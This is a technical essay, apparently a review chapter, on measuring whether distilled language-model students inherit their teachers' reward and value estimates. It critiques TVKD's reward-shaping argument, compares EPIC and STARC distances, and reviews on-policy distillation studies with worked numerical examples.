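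EPIC's guarantee also weakens for text. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits regret, the reward lost under one function by following the policy that is best for the other. Their bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ). The token-level theory uses γ = 1, which makes the factor infinite, so the bound no longer limits regret.

Wulfe and colleagues replaced EPIC's random next states with states predicted by a model of the environment. This helps, but one of their averages still includes moves from one possible next state to a successor of another. For a robot, these two states are usually close enough that the move is nearly realistic. For text, an example would be moving from "The film was fine" to "The film was good and", which is as impossible as moving to a random text.

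### STARC and its use for text

STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that needs only real transitions. Skalse and colleagues put each reward in a standard form, divide it by its size and measure the distance between the results. One of their standard forms uses the values of a fixed policy π. In text, where each token leads to exactly one next state and there is no discounting, it becomes

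c(s, a) = r(s, a) + V^π(s′) − V^π(s).

V^π(s) is the expected total reward if π generates the rest of the response from s. Unlike the soft value, it does not include an entropy bonus. If shaping changes r by the difference of a potential, V^π changes by exactly the amount needed to cancel that change. Any π can be used, but it must be the same for both models.

The token's implicit reward can therefore replace r, because it is the underlying reward after shaping. The calculation then doesn't require logit levels, and the teacher and student can have different reference models. The distance between models A and B in the film example is zero, even though their underlying rewards for "good" had opposite signs.

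For one-token answers, the standard form is the reward minus its average under π. In the earlier example, the teacher and the student gave "yes" the same probability but divided the rest very differently between "perhaps" and "no". With the reference model as π, the standard forms are 0.38, 0.44 and −0.94 for the teacher and 0.81, −2.13 and 1.05 for the student. When each set is divided by the square root of its sum of squares, the Euclidean distance between the two sets is 1.78 out of a possible 2, so the rewards are nearly opposite by this measure.

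Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also proved that the distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low regret and a large one guarantees high regret for some choice of policies. EPIC lacks this two-sided bound. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and the method of Wulfe and colleagues. The proofs assume discounting, so they do not directly cover the undiscounted text version, although shaping still cancels there.

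The main difficulty is the amount of computation required. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating the value functions used in STARC distances can take as much computation as the policy training these distances are meant to avoid. For text, one would estimate V^π by sampling completions. With 20 completions at each of 200 positions, one response would need 4,000 completions, each scored by both models. A study could reduce this number by testing only a few positions per response.

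Sampling error also inflates these distances. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm and found 0.90 between two rewards that differed only by shaping, where the true distance is 0. The distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second target added, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have concluded that two equivalent rewards were quite different. A study of language models should therefore also estimate the teacher's distance from itself, using two independent sets of samples, and compare the students' distances with that figure.

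Both EPIC and STARC ignore the scale of rewards, because in ordinary reinforcement learning doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. With a KL penalty and a fixed β, however, doubling the rewards changes both the best policy and the predicted preferences. These distances can show whether a student's value estimates point in the same direction as its teacher's, but the relative size of the margins needs a separate check.

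A distance that takes much less computation may be good enough for most purposes. Gleave and colleagues used it as a baseline under the name Episode Return Correlation. It compares two reward functions by the correlation between the total rewards they give to complete sequences. Shaping does not affect it if all the sequences start in the same state and end in the same state. In one of their tests the starting states varied, and the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56. Responses to one prompt all start in the same state, and the potential at the end of each is zero, so the condition holds for text if the correlation is computed separately for each prompt. This requires only the log-probabilities of several responses under each model and its reference model.

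*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, recommends distances of this kind for offline evaluation when the true rewards are available. In distillation, the teacher's implicit reward would replace the true rewards, so a small distance would show that the student agrees with the teacher, including where the teacher is wrong.

### Models with different tokenizers

Some teachers and students divide text into tokens differently. One model might split "chlorophyll" into two tokens and the other into three. Their next-token probabilities cannot be compared directly, because the vocabularies do not match and the models predict tokens at different points in the text.

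*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026) handles differences in tokenization by using aligned spans, the shortest stretches of text it can find that begin and end at token boundaries in both models. The reward of a span is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. If the teacher's two tokens for "chlorophyll" have log-ratios of 0.3 and 0.1, and the student's three have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the word's reward is 0.4 in both models. CTPD uses the spans for training, with the teacher as the student's reference model, but they would work equally well for measurement, with each model's log-ratios computed against its own reference.

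Nguyen and colleagues assume that the probability of a span is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is the probability of only one way of dividing the text into tokens, and a model could also produce the same characters with other tokens. The approximation is probably good when nearly all the probability is on the standard division. Margins and rankings don't require spans, because each model can score the complete response in its own tokens.

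Soft values are harder to compare across tokenizers, because part of any difference could come from vocabulary size. They exist at every token boundary and can be compared where the boundaries coincide, but the problem remains there. At β = 1, n logits of zero have a soft value of log n, which is 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Mistral-7B, and 11.8 for one of about 128,000, as in the Llama 3 models. The published value comparison avoids this problem because both of its students belong to the same model family as the teacher.

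### Controls

Even with a well-chosen measure, a distance needs a baseline, and the first one should be a supervised-only student. Margins and token log-ratios are zero by definition for that student, so this baseline needs no extra measurement. For soft values and next-token probabilities, the starting distance must be measured.

Researchers could use a second teacher to test whether a student has learned anything specific to its own teacher. They would train both teachers from the same supervised model on the same preference pairs, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data, and then use each teacher to train a TVKD student. If each student's margins are closer to its own teacher's than to the other teacher's, it has learned something specific to its teacher. If they are equally close to both, the similarity may come from the preference data that all four models share.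 The distance between the two teachers' margins is also a useful benchmark, because a student can hardly be expected to match its teacher more closely than another full-sized model with the same training does.

The prompts should be new to every model. Kwon and colleagues already have suitable prompts in the test portion of DPO-MIX-7K and in HelpSteer2, which they used to train a separate set of models. For models trained on DPO-MIX-7K, the test prompts would show whether agreement extends beyond the training examples, and the HelpSteer2 prompts would show whether it extends to a different kind of request.

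The comparison should include rejected responses as well as preferred ones. Gleave and colleagues showed the danger of leaving out bad behaviour with a reward they called Mirage. It equals the true reward in their maze except near one false goal, where it is higher than at the true goal. On the routes of an expert, who never goes near the false goal, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005, the same as for the true reward compared with itself. On a mixture of expert and random routes, the distance was 0.40. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30, compared with −5 for those trained on the true reward. Preferred responses, like expert routes, can leave out bad behaviour, so a comparison restricted to them could miss a fault just as serious. Responses written by the student would add the mistakes it is most likely to make.

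The comparison should also include paraphrases, to test whether the value estimates depend on wording. The paraphrases should vary in how common their phrasing is, so that if both models score familiar expressions higher, this is not mistaken for a shared preference about content.

Finally, each method needs several training runs. Suppose the divergence varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.028. The published gap of 0.043 is about 1.5 times that, so it could easily be due to chance. With four runs of each method, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.014, and the same gap would be about three times the standard error. Testing one pair of students on more responses would not solve this problem, because it reduces the error from the choice of text but not the variation between training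 runs.

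## Whether the training signal carries the teacher's values

Better measurements would show how close a student's values are to its teacher's, but not why. In TVKD, the teacher's soft values can influence the student only through the shaping terms in the loss. Summing those terms over a response cancels nearly all of the values, leaving one number from the teacher for each preference pair.

### How the shaping terms cancel

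Take a response of T tokens, where s_0 is the prompt and s_T is the finished response. The shaping term for each token is the change in the teacher's soft value V, so the sum over the response is

Ψ(y) = [V(s_1) − V(s_0)] + [V(s_2) − V(s_1)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_(T−1))] = V(s_T) − V(s_0).

Every value between the prompt and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two responses in a pair also share a prompt, so V(s_0) disappears when the loss subtracts one sum from the other. Write V_w and V_l for the teacher's values at the end of the preferred and rejected responses. The quantity inside the TVKD loss is then

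M = m − α(V_w − V_l),

where m is the ordinary DPO margin.

Suppose the teacher's value is 2.0 at the prompt, then 3.1, 1.4 and 2.6 along a three-token preferred response, and 0.9 and 1.9 along a two-token rejected one. The shaping terms are 1.1, −1.7 and 1.2 for the preferred response, which sum to 0.6, and −1.1 and 1.0 for the rejected one, which sum to −0.1. The difference between the sums is 0.7, the same as the difference between the final values, 2.6 − 1.9. Replacing the intermediate values 3.1, 1.4 and 0.9 with any other numbers would not change the loss.

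For a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the teacher supplies about 7,000 numbers. Matching the teacher's 50 largest output probabilities at each position would supply 20,000 numbers for a single pair of 200-token responses. In the photosynthesis example, teacher and student had their largest shaping terms at the same three words. That example concerns values in the middle of a response, which do not affect the loss.

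The teacher's values affect only the weight σ(−M) of each pair in training. When the margin is large, this weight is about e^(α(V_w − V_l)) times what it would be in DPO at the same margin, or 1.6 times for the pair above with α = 0.7. Because some pairs count for more and others for less, a batch can push the student in a different direction than DPO would, but no pair gives the student a target for the value of a partial response.

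### DPO with an offset

A loss of this form already existed. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, wanted to use information about how much better the preferred response is. Their loss is −log σ(m − Δ), with

Δ = α f(score(y_w) − score(y_l)),

where f is an increasing function and the scores come from human ratings or an automatic classifier. TVKD is the case in which f leaves the difference unchanged and the score is the teacher's soft value for the finished response. (This Δ is a property of a pair of responses and has nothing to do with the logit offset.)

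Amini and colleagues also interpret the offset, Δ, using the Bradley-Terry model, which can be understood as adding random noise to each response's implicit reward and preferring the response with the higher total. If the implicit rewards differ by a margin m, the preferred response wins by more than Δ with probability σ(m − Δ). With a margin of 1, it wins 73 per cent of the time, but it wins by more than 0.5 only 62 per cent of the time. Minimising the loss therefore trains the model to separate the two responses by a required amount. In their introduction, Kwon and colleagues similarly describe TVKD as a way to account for "by how much" one response wins.

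Offsets can improve a model without any estimate of future reward. Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, using offsets from a sentiment classifier. They compared models by the classifier's score and by how far each had moved from its starting point, and looked for those that no other model beat on both. With 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, all of these models had been trained with an offset, and with 7,500 pairs about two thirds had. TVKD's gains over DPO could also come from having a useful score for each finished response.

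If the offset passes on anything from the teacher, the effect should appear in the student's margins. Suppose people prefer one response to another 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1. A DPO student that fits these choices exactly has m = 1. A TVKD student that fits them exactly has M = 1, so its margin is m = 1 + α(V_w − V_l). With enough varied data, the student's implicit reward for a complete response would include α times the teacher's final value. Its soft values, which Kwon and colleagues measured, would still depend on a logit level that the loss does not constrain.

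### The problem of final states

This result conflicts with the claim that TVKD leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If α is 0.7 in the same example and the teacher's final value is 2 lower for the preferred response, the added term reverses the preference. The student's best margin is then 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, and the student predicts that people choose the preferred response only 40 per cent of the time.

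Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the general problem. In his example, reaching either of two goals ends the task. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, and starting from a potential of zero, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the worse goal. The final potential can change the learner's preference because it depends on the learner's actions, while the starting potential is the same whatever the learner does.

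His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a sequence ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to sequences cut short by a step limit, which for text would include responses truncated at a maximum length. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that researchers must impose the condition explicitly when the potential is learned, because learning does not guarantee it. This requirement applies to TVKD because its potential comes from a trained teacher's logits.

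But if V_w and V_l are both zero, M equals m, and TVKD becomes plain DPO with nothing from the teacher. In ordinary reinforcement learning, shaping is still useful when the final potential is zero, because methods such as Q-learning update their estimates after every step and can use the intermediate rewards before they cancel. The DPO loss contains only totals for complete responses, so the shaping rewards cancel before the student can learn from them.

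*Reward Machines* (2020) describes a related limitation in a task where an agent fetches coffee and must not break any decorations. Breaking one ends the task, but the agent still receives a shaped reward of 0.9 or 1.0 because the method cannot give good and bad endings different potentials. A preference pair consists of a good ending and a bad one, and the reason to consult a teacher is to tell them apart.

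Some researchers knowingly give up the guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning. If a task rewards only reaching the goal, zero final potentials give every failed attempt the same total, however close it came. A similar defense of TVKD would be that the teacher's final values are informative enough to justify changing the objective. A weaker guarantee would still hold. Judged by the original objective, the policy that is best for the shaped reward is worse than the true optimum by at most α times the range of the teacher's final values. With α = 0.7 and final values that vary by 2, the shortfall is at most 1.4. This bound is useful only if the range is small, and Kwon and colleagues do not report the range.

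### What the invariance proof establishes

Kwon and colleagues prove that shaping changes a response's total reward by V(s_T) − V(s_0). They argue that this change depends only on the start and end states and "not on the specific actions taken". But in the token-level process they take from Rafailov and colleagues, a state consists of all the tokens so far, so the end state contains every action. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) makes the same point about shaping in general, calling the final potential implicitly action-dependent.

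The last step of the proof has a related gap. It gives the shaped Q-value of a token as the original Q-value plus V(s′) − V(s) and concludes that the ranking of tokens is unchanged. But s′ includes the chosen token, so V(s′) can differ between tokens and change the ranking. In the standard result, set out in lecture slides from the University of Toronto, shaping changes Q only by −V(s), which is the same for every token. Later shaping terms cancel V(s′), provided the potential is zero at the end. The lemma is true with that condition added, but the proof omits it.

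The derivation of the loss does not show which final values the researchers used. They set V*(s_T) to zero, but V* is the value function of the student's problem, while the potential is the teacher's value function. In one equation for the version with a reference model, they replace the last token's shaping term with the teacher's value before that token, but if the final potential were zero, the term would be minus α times that value. A few lines later, they sum the ordinary shaping terms over all the tokens, including the last.

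The experiments suggest that the final values were not zero. If they had been zero, α would have had no effect, and the alternative signals that depend only on the position would all have produced the same loss. Kwon and colleagues report that one setting of α clearly worked best, and that MT-Bench scores ranged from 3.45 to 3.97 across the different signals. They also list poor estimates of the teacher's value as a limitation, but such errors could not affect training if the values cancelled. Random variation between runs could explain some of the differences, but non-zero final values are the simpler explanation.

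The paper's contrast between allowed and forbidden signals also does not hold for text. The teacher's log-probability for the chosen token can be written as a difference of potentials, although Kwon and colleagues argue that it cannot. If the potential of a partial response is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to all its tokens so far, adding token a changes the potential by exactly log π(a|s). This works because each partial response has only one history. The potential at the end is the teacher's log-probability for the whole response, which is not zero, so this signal can change the optimal policy for the same reason that the soft value can. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the soft value, and the choice depends on which signal better measures the quality of finished responses.

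### How well the teacher's value judges pairs

Kwon and colleagues tested this by checking how often different scores identified the preferred response. Summed log-probabilities were right 19.56 per cent of the time, length-corrected log-probabilities 19.72 per cent, and the summed shaping term 25.82 per cent. They conclude that the teacher's value function predicts human preference more accurately than log-probabilities do.

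Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. If there were no ties, choosing the response with the *lower* score would have been right 80 per cent of the time for log-probabilities and 74 per cent for the shaping term, so the reversed log-probabilities would predict the labels better than the reversed shaping term. A mistake in the labels or the sign of the comparison would have the same effect and would reverse the paper's conclusion.

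The length-corrected figure is just as low as the one for summed log-probabilities, so long preferred responses are unlikely to explain the result, even though every extra token lowers the sum. Two different texts rarely have exactly the same log-probability, so counting ties as errors is unlikely to have lowered the figure for the shaping term much. The paper does not say which pairs it used for this test, or explicitly whose log-probabilities it summed.

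Taken literally, 25.82 per cent would also mean that the teacher's final value favours the rejected response in most pairs. TVKD would then usually reduce the margin the student has to reach, whereas Amini and colleagues designed their offset to require a larger margin when the preferred response is clearly better.

A second set of results compares alternative signals on DPO-MIX. It includes margin accuracy, which Kwon and colleagues define as the share of test pairs in which the preferred response receives the higher reward. The win rates are against the standard version of TVKD, which scores 50 by construction.

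| Teacher signal | Margin accuracy | MT-Bench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the chosen token | 18.29 | 3.61 | 37.18 |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | 18.31 | 3.43 | 32.50 |
| Highest probability | 28.86 | 3.79 | 36.07 |
| Gap between the two highest probabilities | 30.23 | 3.90 | 48.81 |
| Average logit | 30.23 | 3.45 | 49.42 |
| Soft value | 30.23 | 3.97 | 50.00 |

Three different signals have the same margin accuracy to two decimal places. This is an unlikely coincidence if the figures measure how well the signals themselves rank the pairs, because adding a constant to all the logits changes the average logit and the soft value but not the gap between probabilities. The soft value's margin accuracy also differs from the 25.82 per cent in the first test, although the two tests may have used different pairs.

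The figures could instead describe the trained students' rewards. In their slides, Kwon and colleagues call the measure "test accuracy", which fits this reading better. But then the TVKD student would rank about 70 per cent of test pairs wrongly after being trained to rank such pairs correctly. The paper's main formula omits the reference model from the reward, which might explain part of this. In the experiments on chat data described earlier, implicit rewards that included a reference model ranked about 65 per cent of new pairs correctly.

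On either reading, the soft value is no more accurate than the average logit or the probability gap, even though MT-Bench scores for the three range from 3.45 to 3.97. The accuracy figures therefore do not explain TVKD's advantage, and they are not good evidence that the teacher's soft value is a reliable measure of the quality of finished responses.

### Results with different teachers

The HelpSteer2 experiment with different teachers, described earlier, is better evidence that the training signal carries some information about preferences. Kwon and colleagues also ran DCKD, the output-matching method, with each teacher.

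| Teacher | MT-Bench, TVKD | MT-Bench, DCKD | Reward model, TVKD | Reward model, DCKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.98 | 3.51 | −1.21 | −1.46 |
| Supervised only | 3.73 | 3.38 | −1.46 | −1.70 |
| Instruct | 3.96 | 3.60 | −1.56 | −1.68 |

The TVKD paper emphasises that TVKD beats DCKD with every teacher. However, TVKD with the supervised teacher does not beat plain DPO, which is a harder baseline. The supervised teacher is close to a control whose offsets contain no learned preferences, so this result suggests that an arbitrary offset is not enough to beat DPO.

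The Instruct teacher probably had preference training as well. According to Meta's announcement of its smaller models, *Llama 3.2* (2024), the chat versions were trained with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO, much like Llama 3.1. The student's MT-Bench score therefore fits the idea that a preference-trained teacher helps, but its reward-model score does not. Meta's preference data may, however, have rewarded different qualities from those in HelpSteer2.

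The size of the differences calls for some caution. In the paper's main results, the TVKD student with a DPO teacher has a reward-model score of −1.18 on HelpSteer2, but here it scores −1.21 in what appears to be the same setup. With the lower figure, TVKD's advantage over plain DPO, which scored −1.22, is only 0.01. The 0.25 gap on MT-Bench between the DPO and supervised teachers is larger, but it comes from one run of each.

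If the gap is real, it would show that preference training makes the teacher's final values more useful for setting margins. But DCKD's score also fell by 0.13 when the teacher had only supervised training, so some of the difference may reflect that the preference-trained teacher is better in general. Neither result shows that the student's soft values became more like the teacher's, because Kwon and colleagues report the value comparison for only one teacher.

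### Likeness from pretraining

The student in that comparison already resembled its teacher before TVKD, because Meta had pruned it from the teacher's base model and then distilled that model into it. To recover the performance lost in pruning, Meta continued pretraining the student with the logits of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as targets for each token.

Meta does not say whether its training compared raw logits or the probabilities computed from them. Only comparing raw logits would have taught the small model the level of the large model's logits, and with it the soft values, though pruning may have preserved some of that level even if training compared probabilities.

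Shared ancestry could explain why the TVKD student's divergence was lower than the DPO student's only if the TVKD student also moved less from their common starting point. The best TVKD setting used β = 2, and the DPO student's β is unknown. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 relative to the rejected one. In plain DPO with β = 2, the margin is 4 and the pair's weight has fallen to 0.02, so the student has almost stopped learning from it. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.2 and the weight is 0.45. A student with a large β may therefore stay closer to its starting point, and so to the values it shares with the teacher. Offsets that favour the rejected response would have a similar effect, because they reduce the margin the student needs.

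Unrelated models would avoid this problem. When Kwon and colleagues used a Mistral-7B teacher with the same Llama student, the reward-model score rose from −1.61 with plain DPO to −1.36 with TVKD, and the MT-Bench score rose slightly, as mentioned earlier. The benefit therefore does not seem to require shared ancestry. It does not require matching tokens either, since the teacher can compute its final value using its own tokenizer. The paper does not report the value divergence for this pair, which would be a much better test of inheritance than the published divergence.

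### Runs that would separate the explanations

A few more training runs on the original models could show why the divergence fell. Each would use the same data and starting student as TVKD, with β = 2.

| Run | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | TVKD's β | All offsets |
| The average offset for every pair | The average required margin | Differences between pairs |
| Offsets shuffled among the pairs | The same set of offsets | The link between each offset and its pair |
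| Offsets from a separate reward model | Information about each pair | The teacher's soft values |

If the run with α = 0 also has a divergence of about 1.20, the choice of β explains the published difference. If shuffled offsets give the same result as the real ones, the variation in required margins is enough to produce it, and the teacher's judgement of particular pairs doesn't matter. Shuffling preserves any extreme values, which random offsets with the same average and spread might not. The strongest evidence for the teacher's influence would be if the real offsets lowered the divergence and the shuffled ones did not. The run with a separate reward model would then show whether the teacher's own values matter or whether any good score for finished responses has the same effect. At about three hours each, the four runs would take half a day, not counting repeats with different random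 seeds.

Two checks could be done without new training. Replacing the teacher's intermediate values with random numbers should leave the loss unchanged, which would confirm that the code follows the published formula. Setting the final values to zero should make the loss equal to the plain DPO loss.

The margins test transfer more directly than the soft values do. On new pairs, researchers could subtract the α = 0 student's margin from the TVKD student's and compare the difference with α(V_w − V_l). If the TVKD student has learned the teacher's scores for finished responses, the two quantities should be positively correlated, with a slope approaching 1 if it has learned them fully.

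## Whether a student closer to its teacher is a better student

Kwon and colleagues reported two students' divergence from the teacher's values and their MT-Bench scores, and the TVKD student had both the lower divergence and the higher score. Two students are too few to establish a relation between closeness and quality, though the result suggests one. With two students, the correlation between divergence and score is always 1 or −1, and the closer student would score higher half the time even if the two measures were unrelated. A better test would measure the divergence of students trained with all twelve methods that Kwon and colleagues used on DPO-MIX. With that many students, a rank correlation of 0.6 or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

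Other researchers have compared closeness and quality more directly. They mostly measured closeness in next-token probabilities, which the logit offset does not affect.

### Similar divergences, different quality

Li, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, trained students to prefer the teacher's answers to their own. Their method, DPKD, takes one answer from each model and applies a DPO loss with the teacher's answer as the preferred response. It defines the reward as

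r(x, y) = β log [π_student(y|x)/π_teacher(y|x)],

up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The teacher therefore takes the place of the reference model. This reward does not measure what the teacher prefers. It is zero for every answer if the two models are identical, and positive for answers that are more probable under the student than under the teacher.

Li and colleagues followed a small GPT-2 student through training. Several checkpoints had a reverse KL divergence from the teacher of 0.04 ± 0.02, yet they differed in reward and in ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference answer. In another test, they added random noise to a model, and ROUGE-L varied by as much as 6.23 points while the reverse KL stayed around 0.001. By comparison, the teacher beat a student fine-tuned without the teacher by 4.3 points on one of the test sets.

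The range 0.04 ± 0.02 is wide, with an upper end three times its lower end. In a related experiment, the researchers computed the divergence from only the first token of each answer. If they did so here too, the figure would be weak evidence about the rest of the text. The observation is therefore better evidence that one small divergence is an unreliable guide than that closeness and quality are unrelated. The researchers' main results also give some reason to doubt that the two are linked, because standard distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's output probabilities, scored lower than fine-tuning without a teacher in seven of nine comparisons.

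The divergence can be low at every position even when the student is uncertain. If teacher and student both spread their probability evenly over the same thousand tokens, the divergence is zero, but both are guessing. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes a run on medical questions in which a low forward KL hid this kind of uncertainty in the student's own answers.

### The teacher's log-probability as a reward

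Much of the recent evidence comes from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it. At each position, the training program looks up the probability that each model gives to the token the student chose, and computes a correction:

A = log π_teacher(a|s) − log π_student(a|s).

The correction raises the token's probability if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative. If the token has a probability of 0.5 under the student and 0.1 under the teacher, the correction is log 0.2, or −1.61. The average correction over the student's possible choices is minus the reverse KL, so the corrections are zero when the two models match.

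The reward in this method is the teacher's log-probability, which does not depend on whether the finished answer is correct. It is computed on text the student wrote, which the teacher might never write. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) reports that this supervision becomes less reliable further into the student's responses.

### How a step towards the teacher can lower success

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, analysed what happens when a student moves towards its teacher at a single position s. They define Q_S(s, a) as the expected reward if the student chooses token a and then finishes the answer itself. For a problem with a right answer, this is the student's chance of success. The student's next-token probabilities then shift a small amount ε towards the teacher's:

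π_ε(a|s) ∝ π_student(a|s)^(1−ε) π_teacher(a|s)^ε.

All later choices remain the student's. At the start of this shift, the rates of change are

- reverse KL: −Var(A)
- expected reward: Cov(A, Q_S)

with both taken over the student's own choices. A variance cannot be negative, so the divergence falls whenever the corrections differ between tokens. The covariance can have either sign. If the teacher favours tokens from which the student usually fails, a small step brings the student closer to the teacher and makes it less successful.

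The paper illustrates this with two routes to a solution. The student takes route 1 with probability 0.2 and route 2 with probability 0.8, and the teacher does the reverse. The teacher succeeds 95 per cent of the time on route 1 and 90 per cent on route 2, while the student succeeds 10 per cent of the time on route 1 and 80 per cent on route 2. The correction is log 4 = 1.39 for route 1 and −1.39 for route 2, so the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.77 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −0.31.

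| Student's probability of route 1 | Reverse KL from teacher | Student's success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (its own habit) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 (the teacher's habit) | 0 | 0.24 |

The success rate of a student that copies the teacher's choice of route exactly therefore falls from 66 to 24 per cent. To get back to 66 per cent while still choosing routes as the teacher does, the student would have to succeed on route 1 about 63 per cent of the time instead of 10.

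Real distillation would also teach the student how to finish route 1, but the earlier example rules this out. *When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the student learns both to choose a method and to carry it out. A problem has a safe method and a difficult one. Suppose the student chooses the difficult method 10 per cent of the time, and succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts at that method and 90 per cent of its attempts at the safe one. The teacher chooses the difficult method 90 per cent of the time and succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts at either method. In the table, the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's at both steps together.

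| Share of the way to the teacher | Chance of choosing the difficult method, and of succeeding at it | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.875 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The student's success rate falls at first, and returns to its original level only after the student has covered seven eighths of the distance to its teacher. A student with enough capacity and training would end up better than it started, but a much smaller model may stop partway. Sabbaghi and colleagues also prove that adding an ordinary reward for correct answers does not necessarily prevent the initial decline. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that common losses that compare the models one position at a time can be suboptimal when the student cannot reproduce the teacher.

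### Who finishes the answer

The value of an unfinished answer depends on which model will finish it. In the example with two routes, the chances of success are:

| Position | If the teacher finishes | If the student finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| After route 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| After route 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Teacher and student could mark the same finished answers as correct and still have different values here, because their abilities differ. They should even rank the routes differently. A student that copied the teacher's values exactly would rate route 1 at 0.95, although its own chance of success there is 0.10.

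The same holds for soft values, which assume that every later choice follows the best policy. When the values are computed from the teacher's logits, that policy is the teacher's own. If soft values are estimates of future reward, a small student with exactly the same values as its larger teacher would probably overestimate its own future reward at many positions. Zero divergence in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues would then indicate a fault in the student's estimates.

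A wrong soft value would not change what the student writes, but it would matter to a developer who used the values to choose between partial answers or to decide when a small model should pass a problem to a larger one. The distinction disappears once an answer is complete, because no model has to continue it. TVKD's loss depends only on the teacher's values for complete responses, so this objection applies to the value comparison rather than to the training signal.

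### Following the teacher selectively

Both papers with the examples above also propose training methods that account for the student's chances of success. Xu and colleagues use a program to check each answer, then give more weight to corrections that agree with the result, meaning those that reinforce tokens in right answers or suppress tokens in wrong ones. They give less weight to other corrections and keep the total correction per answer the same. Sabbaghi and colleagues weight each of the teacher's preferred tokens by its advantage for the student, which is Q_S(s, a) minus the student's average Q_S at that position. They estimate this advantage from the student's ordinary answers and the results of those answers, without sampling extra continuations.

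All the models in the table belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. AIME, AMC and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and MultiPL-E tests programming in several languages. For Sabbaghi and colleagues, the plain distillation column gives the better of the forward and reverse KL results.

| Study | Student | Test | Before | Plain distillation | Selective method | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1.7B | Seven mathematics tests | 3.3 | 42.7 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
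| Xu and colleagues | 4B | Seven mathematics tests | 5.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 46.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.7B | Two programming tests | 42.6 | 59.6 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 1.7B | AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 32.6 | 35.0 | – |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 1.7B | AMC | 40.1 | 61.8 | 65.1 | – |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 1.7B | HMMT | 5.8 | 16.0 | 15.8 | – |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 1.7B | MultiPL-E | 31.4 | 33.3 | 32.5 | – |

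The selective methods usually beat plain distillation, but by much less than plain distillation beats no distillation. The four-billion-parameter student beats its teacher even with plain distillation. A perfect copy of the teacher would score about 46.4, so the remaining differences between the two models must, on balance, help the student.

Xu and colleagues checked that it mattered which answers were labelled right and wrong. On three of the tests, shuffling those labels among answers lowered scores by 1.7 points on average, and reversing the weighting lowered them by 3.8. For much of training, about half of the plain correction, measured by size, went against the answer's result. Not all of that half is harmful, since a right answer can contain a bad step and a wrong answer a good one. Neither paper reports how far the trained students ended up from their teachers, so the gains show that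 following a teacher selectively helps, but not that the better students were further away.

Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the effect of individual corrections. They took 512 answers by the 1.7-billion-parameter student, replaced one token in each with the teacher's top-ranked token, and had the student finish the answer from there. When they replaced the token at the position where the models disagreed most, a wrong answer became right in 9.6 per cent of cases and a right answer became wrong in 9.8 per cent. At random positions, the figures were 6.9 and 8.0 per cent. On average, the replacements did not help the student. The experiment has no control in which the student finishes again from its own token, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. That variation could hide a small benefit, but a large one should still have been visible.

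### Agreement in preferences without good answers

A student can also adopt its teacher's preferences and write badly as a result. Cui and colleagues compared two distillation runs, testing each on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

| | Successful run | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy before | 20.9% | 0.2% |
| Student's accuracy after | 37.1% | 5.4% |
| Teacher's accuracy | 39.3% | 19.6% |
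| Student's answers cut off at the length limit | 16.5% | 99.4% |
| Student's answers with severe repetition | 0% | 38.0% |

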